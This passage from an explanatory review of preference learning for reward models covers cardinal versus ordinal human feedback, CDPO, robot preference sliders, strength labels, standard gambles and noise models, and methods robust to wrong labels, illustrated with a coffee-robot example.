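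This is the most direct test of the argument, and the result clearly supports it. But the labelers stated their amounts before choosing between the models, so they could have added the amounts up. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

The second experiment used a reward model to simulate human preferences. The model gave CDPO the exact difference in reward between two answers and gave DPO only the sign. The same reward model then scored the trained chatbots. CDPO's average score was 50% higher, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. However, these labels contained no mistakes, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to a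 forecast.

In the third experiment, they trained chatbots on the labelers' real judgments.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

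CDPO favoured the preferred answer about as often as DPO, but it did better when the choice mattered more and worse on matters of style. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided which differences were stylistic. One would expect this pattern from a method that gives up small improvements to get large ones.

The Arena-Hard result is a relative gain of about 55%, but from a very small base. Both chatbots lost more than 94% of the time, and the gap between them is 2.1 percentage points, with no error bars. The other gaps vary with the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With a penalty a tenth as strong, CDPO's lead on the measure weighted by willingness to pay grew from 4 points to 28. With a penalty two and a half times as strong, both methods favoured the preferred answer only 34% of the time. CDPO led on the weighted measure at all three settings, but the size of its lead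 is hard to trust when the results vary this much.

### Sliders for robots

The slider that Wilde and colleagues gave to robot users runs from −1, a strong preference for trajectory Q, to 1, a strong preference for trajectory P. Let δ be the largest difference in reward between any two available trajectories, and let α be the fraction of δ at which this user pushes the slider all the way. A slider position ψ between the two ends then means

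w·(φ(P) − φ(Q)) = ψαδ.

A plain comparison limits the possible weights to a half-space. A slider answer gives an equation, so for known α and δ the possible weights lie on a flat surface inside that half-space. If the user pushes the slider to the end, the possible weights still form a half-space, but its boundary is further in. The possible weights after a slider answer therefore always lie within the set left by a plain comparison, and the worst possible error can't be larger as long as users answer exactly as the model assumes.

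For the coffee robot, suppose the available plans are A, B, C and D, and α is 1. For every t between 0.4 and 0.5, the largest difference is between C and B, and it equals 1. Plan A beats plan B by 5t − 2, so a user with t = 0.42 sets the slider to 0.1 and a user with t = 0.48 sets it to 0.4. These users gave identical answers when asked only which plan was better, but a single slider position distinguishes them.

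That depends on knowing α. Another user, with t = 0.44, might push the slider all the way at half the largest difference. They would also set it to 0.4, but they want F, while the user with t = 0.48 wants E. Asking both users to compare C with D distinguishes them, because the user with t = 0.48 sets the slider to 0.12 and the user with t = 0.44 sets it to 0.72. This is why Wilde and colleagues learn α along with the weights.

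Real users also position the slider imprecisely. Wilde and colleagues estimated from pilot trials that their random errors had a standard deviation of 0.35. An error of that size when comparing A with B would shift the coffee robot's estimate of t by 0.07, most of the width of the interval. With this much noise, an answer gives a band of likely weights instead of a thin surface.

The slider still helped in their tests. In simulations of a car with ten features, they compared it with three buttons labelled "A", "B" and "about equal". After 20 questions, the cosine between the learned and true weights was about 0.1 higher with the slider, whether they chose questions by information gain, by regret or at random.

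Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which users taught a robot how to serve a drink. After ten questions of each kind, the weights learned from the slider predicted new answers much better than those learned from the buttons. But people did not rate the robot's final behaviour significantly higher. The slider version scored 3.6 out of 5 against 3.9 for the button version when questions were random, and 4.5 against 4.2 when they were chosen by information gain. People also found the slider harder to use, rating its ease at 3.8 and 3.6 in the two studies, against 4.5 and 4.6 for the buttons. Wilde and colleagues suspect that the task was too simple, because ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good trajectory.

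### Can people say how much?

The labelers in Whitfill and Slocum's study said how much they would pay, but they never had to pay it. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing a 2005 meta-analysis, which found that hypothetical and real offers are not very different. Exaggeration would do no harm if everyone exaggerated by the same factor, because only the relative sizes of the offers matter. But people may exaggerate more on some topics than on others. For example, they might say they would pay a great deal to correct medical advice because it sounds responsible and they don't have to pay. The labelers also earned bonuses for agreeing with each other, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would enter.

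A more serious worry is that a labeler may have no amount in mind until asked for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites experiments on preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher number. It also found unstable numbers in existing feedback data. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When annotators rated the harmfulness of two prompts with the same meaning, their two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases.

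Those annotators scored one item at a time, and valuing the difference between two answers shown side by side should be easier. But none of Whitfill and Slocum's three checks on their data involved asking a labeler to price the same improvement twice, so the reliability of the amounts is unknown.

People also use scales differently, so one labeler's $5 may express the same strength of preference as another's $50. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, which stops a labeler who gives large amounts from dominating the data. This works if every labeler saw a similar mix of important and trivial differences. If one labeler got most of the medical questions, the division would shrink differences that were in fact large. It also gives every labeler about the same influence, which is a decision about how to treat people who disagree. On a small set of shared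 examples, the labelers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid comparing scales between people. They sort one person's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, then fit a reward function whose differences follow the same order and stay above zero. They use only the order within each person's list, so it doesn't matter if one annotator says "clear" where another would say "slight". But their method discards the exact amounts, including the information that one error is 500 times as important as another.

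### Tests of strength labels

Most datasets that record strength of preference use a few labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better", instead of amounts of money. These labels carry information. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) took comparisons of chatbot answers judged by several annotators, set one annotator aside, and kept only the cases in which the others agreed about which answer was better. The annotator they had set aside chose the same answer 96.4% of the time when the others' preferences were weak, and 100% of the time when they were strong.

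In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of 40,476 comparisons, annotators agreed closely on the strength of a preference as well as its direction, with a weighted kappa of 0.890, where 1 means perfect agreement. Careful cleaning can account for part of such high agreement. The earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reached a kappa of 0.878 only after dropping outlying annotations and pairs with no overall preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on the "much better" comparisons, because annotators often changed their minds about the "slightly better" ones.

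Khorasani and colleagues caution that their check doesn't show that the steps between labels are equal. It also can't distinguish a large difference in value from a small amount of noise. An annotator may call an answer "much better" because they are certain that the other one contains a typo, even if they hardly care about typos.

Developers who use the labels have to turn them into numbers. One common method multiplies the loss for each comparison by 3, 2 or 1, depending on its label. Under that coding, four slight improvements count for more than one dangerous medical error. With the values in Whitfill and Slocum's example, it would take more than 500 slight improvements to outweigh the error.

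In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide the possible reward differences into ranges, one for each label, and learn the boundaries from the data together with the reward function. A label then means only that the difference probably falls in its range.

On RewardBench, a standard benchmark, this reduced the number of wrong rankings from 433 with a plain Bradley-Terry model to 282. The average size of the wrong differences also fell by 87%, although some of that may come from a penalty on the boundaries that keeps all the numbers small. The advantage over other ways of using the same labels was less consistent. The best version of the method had the highest average on RewardBench in three of six combinations of dataset and language model. It was better at predicting how strong a preference was, with 72.5% of its predictions within one step of the true label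 on a seven-step scale, compared with 48.7% for the best alternative.

Other recent tests found smaller gains:

- Kaufmann and colleagues added annotators' stated strength, "slight" or "clear", to a reward model's training. Its score on RewardBench 2 rose by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). When they measured strength by how many of four annotators agreed, the gain was 3.0 points.
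- Khorasani and colleagues changed DPO so that a stronger label demanded a larger gap between the two answers. With a reward model as judge, the resulting chatbot beat plain DPO on 50.6% of 800 prompts when they trained a small language model and 54.8% when they trained a larger one. The larger chatbot's win rate rose to 65.3% when they also corrected for answer length and learned how much to trust the labels on each prompt. SimPO, a rival method that uses no strength labels, reached 58.9%.

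So strength labels alone seem to add little, at least on these measures. But the benchmarks mostly check whether a reward model puts the better answer to a single prompt first, and plain comparisons already contain that information. Strength can help only indirectly, for example by helping the reward model generalise. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one step and found that the average score on RewardBench hardly changed, which suggests that the benchmark is not very sensitive to how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem is about trade-offs between prompts, and testing it requires people to choose between whole models. Among these studies, people did this only in Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment, where the models differed on three prompts.

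## When an ordering is enough to recover magnitudes

An ordering can be enough to estimate a magnitude, even though Whitfill and Slocum's theorem suggests that people have to state it directly. The coffee robot's user only said which of two plans was better, but two of those answers showed that a unit of care is worth between 1 and 1.5 units of speed.

### Three separate items

Suppose a person ranks three items, a above b above c. Rewards of (2, 1, 0), (100, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1, 0) all fit this ranking, so they imply the same choice between any two of the items. But they differ on whether getting b for certain is better than tossing a fair coin for a or c. Item b is worth 1 in each case, while the coin toss is worth 1 under the first rewards, 50 under the second and 0.75 under the third.

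Ranking more items doesn't reveal how far apart their rewards are. An order determines a reward function only up to a strictly increasing transformation, because such a transformation never changes which of two rewards is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two gambles. The first has an even chance of 2 or 4, which averages 3, and the second has an even chance of 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of all four options unchanged but raises the second average to 5, above the first. Averages of ordinal rewards are therefore meaningless, and a robot needs averages whenever its actions have uncertain results.

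Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the best action. In their example, a safe action is worth 0, and a risky action leads to a win or a loss with equal probability. The loss is worth −10. The robot should take the risk if the win is worth 11, but not if the win is worth 9. In both cases, a person who compares the three outcomes without error ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last.

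A second proof in the same paper involves no chance. For example, suppose a robot can leave a corridor in one step worth −10, or in two steps of equal value. The longer route is better if each of its steps is worth −4, for a total of −8, but worse if each is worth −6, for a total of −12. Someone who compares only single steps gives the same answers in both cases, because −4 and −6 are both better than −10.

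*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) gives an example on a small grid where an ordering was not enough to recover magnitudes. One path was good, a second was much worse, and a third was slightly worse than the second. A Bayesian learner given all three comparisons between the paths failed to capture how much better the first path was. Papadimitriou and Brown fixed this by having a person specify that the gap between the first and second paths was about twice the gap between the second and third, then adjusting the model until its rewards matched.

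### Comparing bundles

Asking one more question, whether the person prefers both steps of the longer route or the direct exit, would settle the corridor example. The answer still gives only an order, but the value of the longer route is now the sum of the rewards for its two steps.

The same method works for a, b and c if c is worth nothing and the person can have several of an item. Offered one a or three b's, someone with rewards (2, 1, 0) takes the b's, and someone with rewards (100, 1, 0) takes the a. The learner can keep adding b's until the person switches from the a to the b's. If the person switches at n b's, a is worth between n − 1 and n b's. Repeating this with ten a's instead of one gives roughly another decimal place.

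The coffee robot's questions worked this way, with speed and care as the goods. When the user chose A over B, they gave up 2 units of care for 3 of speed, so a unit of care is worth at most 1.5 units of speed. When they chose C over D, they gave up 3 units of speed for 3 of care, so a unit of care is worth at least 1 unit of speed. More trade-offs of this kind can narrow the range as far as the designer likes.

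All of this assumes that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose a is worth 2 and the first b is worth 1, but the second b adds only 0.5 and the third only 0.25. Three b's are then worth 1.75, so the person chooses a over them, and the learner wrongly concludes that a is worth more than three times as much as one b.

A designer can test part of this assumption. Under a linear reward, a user who prefers (4, 1) to (1, 3) must also prefer (5, 1) to (2, 3), because the difference between the options is the same in both pairs. If a careful user keeps violating this pattern, the linear form is wrong, at least for those features.

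However, no comparison of definite plans can test whether the reward is the weighted sum itself or some increasing function of it. At t = 0.45, the weighted sum is 3.1 for plan C, 2.1 for plan B and 2.6 for plan G. For a user whose reward is the weighted sum, an even chance of C or B is exactly as good as G. For a second user, whose reward is the square of the sum, the gamble is better, at 7.01 against 6.76. For a third, whose reward is its square root, G is better. All three users would rank the robot's plans identically. So we can learn from bundles how much speed a unit of care is worth, but to measure the gap between two plans we must also assume that the reward is linear. This assumption matters only if the robot has to choose among plans with uncertain results.

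### Comparing lotteries

A learner that needs to know about risk can ask about risk. The usual method is the standard gamble, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. They choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and the questioner varies the chance until they no longer care which they get. If this happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. In general, if p is the chance of the best item at which the person is indifferent,

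p = (R(middle) − R(worst)) / (R(best) − R(worst)).

A person can be asked to choose between b for certain and a lottery that gives a with probability p and c otherwise. Someone with rewards (2, 1, 0) for a, b and c is indifferent at p = 1/2, and someone with rewards (100, 1, 0) is indifferent at p = 1/100. Each answer is an ordinary choice between two options and can halve the remaining range for the indifference point. Ten error-free answers would narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width.

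John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this works for anyone whose preferences between lotteries obey four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if they prefer L to M and M to N, they prefer L to N.
- Continuity: for any best, middle and worst option, some chance of the best and otherwise the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
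- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.

A person who satisfies all four conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some reward function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, this function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that one can only multiply it by a positive number and add a constant without changing the choices it implies. Squaring it, for example, would change some choices between lotteries.

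People most famously break the independence axiom. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais set out two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No reward function fits both preferences. If the reward for winning nothing is set to 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × R($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × R($5 million), and the second implies the reverse.

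If people give extra weight to certainty, the standard gamble gives the wrong magnitudes. Suppose the true rewards of a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0, but the person will give up a sure b only for a gamble with at least a 70% chance of a and c otherwise. The learner then places b 0.7 of the way from c to a, and estimates that a is worth about 1.4 times as much as b instead of twice as much.

Economists also disagree about what the numbers measure when people do obey the axioms. John Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002) recounts that Leonard Savage warned against confusing the von Neumann–Morgenstern function with the older idea of utility in situations without risk, and that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". A person might insist on a high chance of Cardiff because Bangkok is nearly as good or because they dislike gambling, and the standard gamble gives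 the same number in both cases. The difference hardly matters for a robot that will take risks on the person's behalf, since both reasons should affect its choice, but it matters a good deal to anyone using the numbers to measure how much the person benefits from each holiday.

### Learning from decisions made under uncertainty

People make choices between lotteries all the time without anyone setting up a gamble for them. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied what an observer can learn from such choices. One of their examples is an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. (The two correct decisions could have costs as well, but Laidlaw and Russell show that a single number c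 is enough to describe the trade-off.) If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good when

q(1 − c) ≥ (1 − q)c, which simplifies to q ≥ c.

The doctor treats every patient whose probability of a heart attack is at least c. If c is 10%, the doctor is acting as if a missed heart attack were nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The observer can infer this ratio from a series of yes-or-no decisions.

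To estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to see

ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how often cases close to the threshold come up. If the probabilities of heart attack were spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c would be 1, and about 74 decisions would place c within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases were a tenth as common, it would take about 740. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

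When the right decision is always obvious, we can learn nothing about c. Everyone would release a traveller who tests negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test, however they weigh freedom against public health. But if the traveller has symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities may disagree. Inferring c therefore requires decisions made under uncertainty.

An imperfect doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but uses them as well as possible, also has a threshold. If the observer knows which information the doctor ignores, the same number of decisions is enough. Otherwise, the observer has to work that out too, and the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If the observer assumes only that the doctor is close to optimal, c can remain unknown no matter how many decisions the observer sees.

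These results are theorems without supporting experiments, and they assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor maximises expected value. The first assumption is demanding. If a doctor treats patients whose true risk is 10% because she believes it is 20%, the observer infers a trade-off of nine to one when hers is actually four to one.

Knox and colleagues propose that comparisons can also carry information about risk if people judge how good a decision was, measured by its regret, instead of how it turned out. In their example of the safe and risky actions, the answers then depend on how much a win is worth. If it is worth 11, someone who judges this way prefers the risky action even when it loses, and if it is worth 9, they prefer the safe action even when the risky one wins. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, the learner can always find a reward function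 with the same best policies as the true one, even if people never make mistakes. In a delivery task on a grid, this model also predicted people's choices better than the usual one, which adds up the reward in each clip. But nothing in that task happened by chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would overlook bad luck.

### Reading strength from how often people agree

The remaining method asks the same question many times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if people choose A over B a fraction p of the time, then

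R(A) − R(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Agreement of 75% implies a reward difference of 1.1, 99% implies 4.6 and 99.9% implies 6.9. Someone whose rewards for a, b and c are (2, 1, 0) would pick a over b about 73% of the time, while someone with rewards (100, 1, 0) would practically never pick b over a. Mistakes therefore reveal the size of reward differences, which perfect answers would not, though Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise carry no such information.

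The inferred sizes of reward gaps also depend on how people's mistakes are modeled. The gap at 99.9% agreement is 4.6 times the gap at 75% under Thurstone's bell-curve model, and 6.3 times under Bradley-Terry. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, 94% agreement implies a Bradley-Terry gap of 4.5 instead of 2.8. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model, but only by adding specific assumptions about the noise.

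Without any assumption about the noise, choice rates don't even show which option is better. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (*Time Will Tell*, 2018) prove that a person can choose x over y more than half the time even though y has the higher utility. Suppose x seems better by 1 60% of the time, and y seems better by 3 the other 40%. The person picks x more often, but y is better by 0.6 on average.

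Their remedy is to time the answers, since people usually decide faster when the difference is larger. In this example the choices of y would be the quick ones, so an analyst could tell that the minority answers reflect strong preferences. If x wins 60% of the time, the analyst can conclude that x is at least as good provided that, at every moment, the share of y choices already made is no more than 1.5 times (60% divided by 40%) the share of x choices already made. This requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, only that larger differences produce faster answers. If the analyst also assumes that the noise is symmetric, response times can show which of two options is better when the person has compared each only with a third.

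Kaufmann and colleagues warn that response times also depend on how fast each annotator works and how complicated the task is. Their method partly removes these effects by ranking each person's comparisons separately. In simulations, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61–83% as much data. The response times were simulated too, so real ones may help less.

### Easy questions and important ones

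Even a correct model of mistakes would measure how easily people can tell two answers apart, not how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two pairs of answers, one where the worse answer contains an obvious spelling error and one where it contains dangerous medical advice. People would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry assigns both improvements about the same size. If only a specialist could spot the dangerous advice, ordinary annotators might split 55 to 45, and Bradley-Terry would assign that improvement a very small size.

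Whitfill and Slocum also object that the amounts their labelers were willing to pay are more bunched in the middle, with thinner tails, than a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence than the spelling example, because Bradley-Terry restricts the noise in repeated answers to one question but not how the true differences are spread across thousands of different questions.

As Whitfill and Slocum note, preference datasets typically contain a single comparison for each pair of answers, and one label can't distinguish 55% agreement from 99.9%. Even 100 labels often couldn't distinguish 99% from 99.9%. The chance that all 100 favour the same answer is 37% if true agreement is 99%, and 90% if it is 99.9%.

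A reward model still produces differences of various sizes, because it generalises from one pair to similar ones. If fixing a spelling error wins in a thousand different pairs, the network tends to assign it a large gap. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that standard RLHF relies entirely on this generalisation for information about the strength of preferences. The network therefore learns how consistently a kind of improvement wins, which is the same mixture of importance and ease.

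Pooling labels from many people adds another ambiguity. If 75% of labels favor one answer, everyone may be fairly unsure, or three quarters of people may be certain of that answer and the rest certain of the other. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify the mix of preferences in a group, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers.

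### What remains unknown

Each method leaves something open even when its assumption is true.

| What people compare | Assumption that gives sizes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bundles | The reward is a weighted sum | Overall scale, zero point, and the weight of any feature that no question traded off |
| Lotteries | People maximise expected reward | Overall scale and zero point |
| The same pair, many times | Mistakes follow a known formula | Zero point, and the scale except relative to the noise |

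The overall scale of the rewards doesn't affect one person's choices, but the zero point can. Knox and colleagues describe a robot that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, because both totals rise by the same amount. But the robot now earns a point for every step, so its best policy is never to reach the goal. Comparing clips of different lengths would solve this problem. For example, comparing a step with doing nothing would show whether the step is worth more or less than zero. This is why Skalse and colleagues found so little ambiguity when people could compare parts of trajectories of any length.

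Reward scores for a chatbot's answers have a different zero point for each prompt, so a score of 7 for a medical answer and 5 for a cooking answer doesn't show that the medical answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

None of these methods puts two people's rewards on a common scale either. Two people might rank the three holidays identically and both be indifferent at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one of them could still love Cardiff while the other considers it only the least bad option. Adding up their rewards requires a separate decision about how to compare them.

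### The impossibility theorem again

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns people who only compare answers to the same prompt. Ana and Ben can agree on all of these comparisons, and even on every lottery over answers to one prompt, while disagreeing about which prompt matters more. Preferences over these lotteries determine the relative sizes of differences in value within the medical prompt and within the cooking prompt, but not how large the differences in one are compared with those in the other.

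One ordinal question would tell Ana and Ben apart: "Would you rather have the better medical answer with the worse cooking answer, or the reverse?" Ana picks the first and Ben picks the second. Each option is a bundle that covers both prompts. A whole language model is a larger bundle, and it is also a lottery because it samples its answers at random. By Whitfill and Slocum's own result, a complete ordering of models leaves only the overall scale and each prompt's zero point undetermined, and neither affects which model is best. Their conclusion that alignment needs cardinal feedback is therefore too strong. The feedback has to include trade-offs between prompts, but people can express those trade-offs through either numbers or choices.

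Willingness to pay is closely related to such choices. A labeler who is asked "Would you pay $5 for the better answer?" is choosing between the better answer with $5 less and the worse answer with the $5 kept. Repeating the question at different prices would find the most the labeler would pay, using only yes-or-no answers. Asking the labeler to state that amount directly skips these steps, but both methods assume that value is linear in money.

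The best argument for asking labelers for amounts is therefore that it saves effort. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeler could need weeks to choose between two full chatbots. Smaller bundles are easier to judge, but in their example, finding the ratio would mean weighing one medical correction against about 500 improvements in style. With a lottery, the labeler would have to choose between a 1 in 500 chance of the correction and one certain improvement in style, and few people are likely to have a steady opinion about such odds.

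## Wrong answers and missing features

A feasible set protects the user only if it contains the true reward, and one wrong answer can exclude that reward. Suppose the coffee robot's user has a true t of 0.48. The first two answers correctly place t between 0.4 and 0.5, but the user answers the robot's third question incorrectly.

If the wrong answer implies that t is at least 0.55, no weights fit all three answers, so the feasible set is empty. The robot can then detect an error, but it can't tell whether the second or third answer is wrong. If the wrong answer instead implies that t is at most 0.42, the set shrinks to the interval from 0.4 to 0.42. This interval excludes 0.48, but the three answers are still consistent, so the robot detects no error. F is the best plan throughout the interval, so a robot that uses minimax regret chooses F and calculates a largest possible loss of zero, while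 the user, who wants E, loses 0.28.

Later answers can't restore 0.48 to the set. A correct answer implying that t is at least 0.46 would expose the mistake by emptying the set. But a robot that skips questions whose answers it can already infer from earlier ones, as Shi and Knox's procedure does, will never ask the question that would produce that answer. A designer can guard against this by having the robot occasionally ask such a question anyway.

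Even rare mistakes can cause trouble. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, 20 answers will include at least one mistake 64% of the time.

### Allowing for mistakes

With the Bradley-Terry model, later answers can outweigh a mistake, but this takes more questions. Suppose the user answers as consistently as if the weights were ten times as long, and the third pair has a reward difference of 5t − 2.1 in the original units. The wrong answer then multiplies the odds of t = 0.41 against t = 0.48 by 13, and the user has to answer the same question correctly three times to reverse that. The designer also has to give up some convenient mathematical methods. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used linear programs to choose questions only when answers were error-free. For fallible simulated users, they fitted ten reward models and asked about the pairs where the models' predictions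 varied most.

A noise model needs a noise level, which the designer may get wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this error for a robot that learns from orders. If the robot fits its weights by maximum likelihood, the wrong noise level only rescales them, so the robot takes the same actions. A robot that averages over a posterior may act differently, because the assumed noise determines how much the evidence counts relative to the prior. The maximum-likelihood result requires the length of the weight vector to be free, so it doesn't cover the coffee robot, whose designer fixes that length.

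An "about equal" button helps when two options are too close for the user to choose between. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) codes a preference for the first option as 1, for the second as 0, and "equivalent" as 0.5. The model fits a label of 0.5 best when it gives each option a probability of one half, so fitting this label moves the two rewards closer together. In a feasible set, the answer leaves a band instead of a half-space. If "about equal" means a reward difference of at most 0.25, giving that answer for A and B places t between 0.35 and 0.45. But the designer has to guess that threshold. If the user presses the button for differences of up to 0.5, t could be between 0.3 and 0.5, and the narrower band wrongly excludes a user with t = 0.48. The button also doesn't help someone who misreads the question.

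Another remedy is to add slack, which lets each answer's inequality fail by some amount, and have the program find the weights with the smallest total failure. Suppose the false answer that implied t ≥ 0.55 came from a pair with a reward difference of 5t − 2.75. The smallest total is then 0.25, at t = 0.5. The set is no longer empty, but the solution lies at the end of the true interval nearest to the mistake, where the robot chooses E. A user with t = 0.42 would have wanted F. The solution satisfies the second answer only because the difference between C and D changes faster with t, at 6 per unit instead of 5. If the third pair's difference had changed by more than 6 per unit, the solution would have been t = 0.55, which violates the correct answer.

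*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a more selective kind of slack to train language models. It adjusts only the comparisons that contradict the model's predictions and gives the rest full weight. With 10–30% of the labels flipped, the resulting policy was preferred to one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. The paper also proves that when each pair has only one label, a method can reliably identify the flipped labels only if the reward difference is on the scale of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For smaller differences, a large dataset will contain some genuine choices of the lower-reward response that look exactly like flipped labels.

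### Voting over batches

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, keep a feasible set of neural-network rewards and cut it one batch of answers at a time. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample 16 reward networks from the current set.
2. Plan trajectories using the networks' average reward, divide them into segments, and ask about pairs of segments on which the networks disagree, until there are ten answers. A pair qualifies only if at least five of the 16 networks disagree with the rest.
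3. Give each candidate reward one vote for every answer in the batch that it agrees with, and keep only the candidates with all ten votes.

The set of surviving networks has no simple shape, so the program can't store it directly. Instead, it uses a smooth approximation of the vote count to search for high-scoring networks from many starting points. It then discards any that fail the exact count and replaces them with slightly altered copies of those that pass.

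If every answer is correct and the initial set contains the true reward, every later set also contains it, because the true reward gets all ten votes each time. Xie and colleagues also bound the number of correct answers needed to predict the person's choices. For a fixed reward family and set of possible questions, the bound grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error rate. With randomly chosen pairs, it would grow roughly with 1/ε.

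A second lemma shows that a single false answer removes the true reward from that batch's cut and from every later set. To prevent this, the designer chooses a share γ of false answers to tolerate in each batch of N, and the program keeps every candidate with at least (1 − γ)N votes, rounded down. With N = 10 and γ = 0.2, a candidate needs eight votes. If no batch contains more than two false answers, the true reward gets at least eight votes each time and is kept.

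The coffee robot can treat its three answers as one batch and tolerate one mistake, so it keeps every value of t that agrees with at least two answers. If the false answer is t ≤ 0.42, the remaining interval runs from 0 to 0.5. It contains the true value of 0.48 again, but it is five times as wide as the interval from the two correct answers. Minimax regret still selects F, but the largest possible loss is now 0.5, where before it was falsely guaranteed to be zero. If the false answer is t ≥ 0.55, the remaining values form two separate intervals, from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.55 to 1. This set is not convex, so linear programs that rely on convexity no longer apply directly.

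Xie and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble fitted with the Bradley-Terry model on three control tasks. A program answered the comparisons from a known reward and flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of its answers. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Using the true reward | Bradley-Terry, 0% false | Bradley-Terry, 30% false | Batch cutting, 0% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
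|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 | 42.8 | 137.8 | 111.3 |
| Walking | 472.9 | 444.4 | 277.0 | 459.4 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 | 69.3 | 134.7 | 106.5 |

Batch cutting also did better in three harder tasks, two with a robotic hand and one with a four-legged robot, when 20% of answers were false. But the false answers still lowered performance. The four-legged robot's score fell from −44 to −76, compared with −31 for the true reward. Xie and colleagues also allowed 33–60% more batches in the tests with false answers.

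These tests favoured the method because the program flipped a fixed share of each batch and γ matched that share exactly, so no batch ever exceeded the limit. A person who makes independent mistakes 20% of the time would make more than two in a batch of ten about 32% of the time. Over the 120 batches allowed for the walking task, that person would almost certainly exceed the limit at least once, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The designer can choose a larger γ, which removes fewer candidates per batch, though in the walking task a γ of 30% did little harm when the true rate was 20%. *RoDiF* (2026), which uses the same voting rule to tune robot policies directly, also requires an upper limit on the share of false labels.

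### When the features leave something out

Suppose the coffee robot's user also dislikes noise, which the robot doesn't measure. The user gives speed a weight of 0.6 and care 0.4, and subtracts 0.3 for each unit of noise. On the office's hard floor, each plan's noise equals its speed, so the user answers as if speed had a weight of 0.3. Rescaling the weights of speed and care to sum to 1 gives t = 3/7, or about 0.43.

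This user prefers A to B and C to D, as before. More questions on the hard floor would narrow the interval around 0.43 without producing a contradiction, and the robot would correctly choose F. If the office then installs a carpet that silences the robot, E becomes worth 3.6 to the user and F 2.0. The robot still chooses F, and the extra questions have only made it more certain of the wrong weights.

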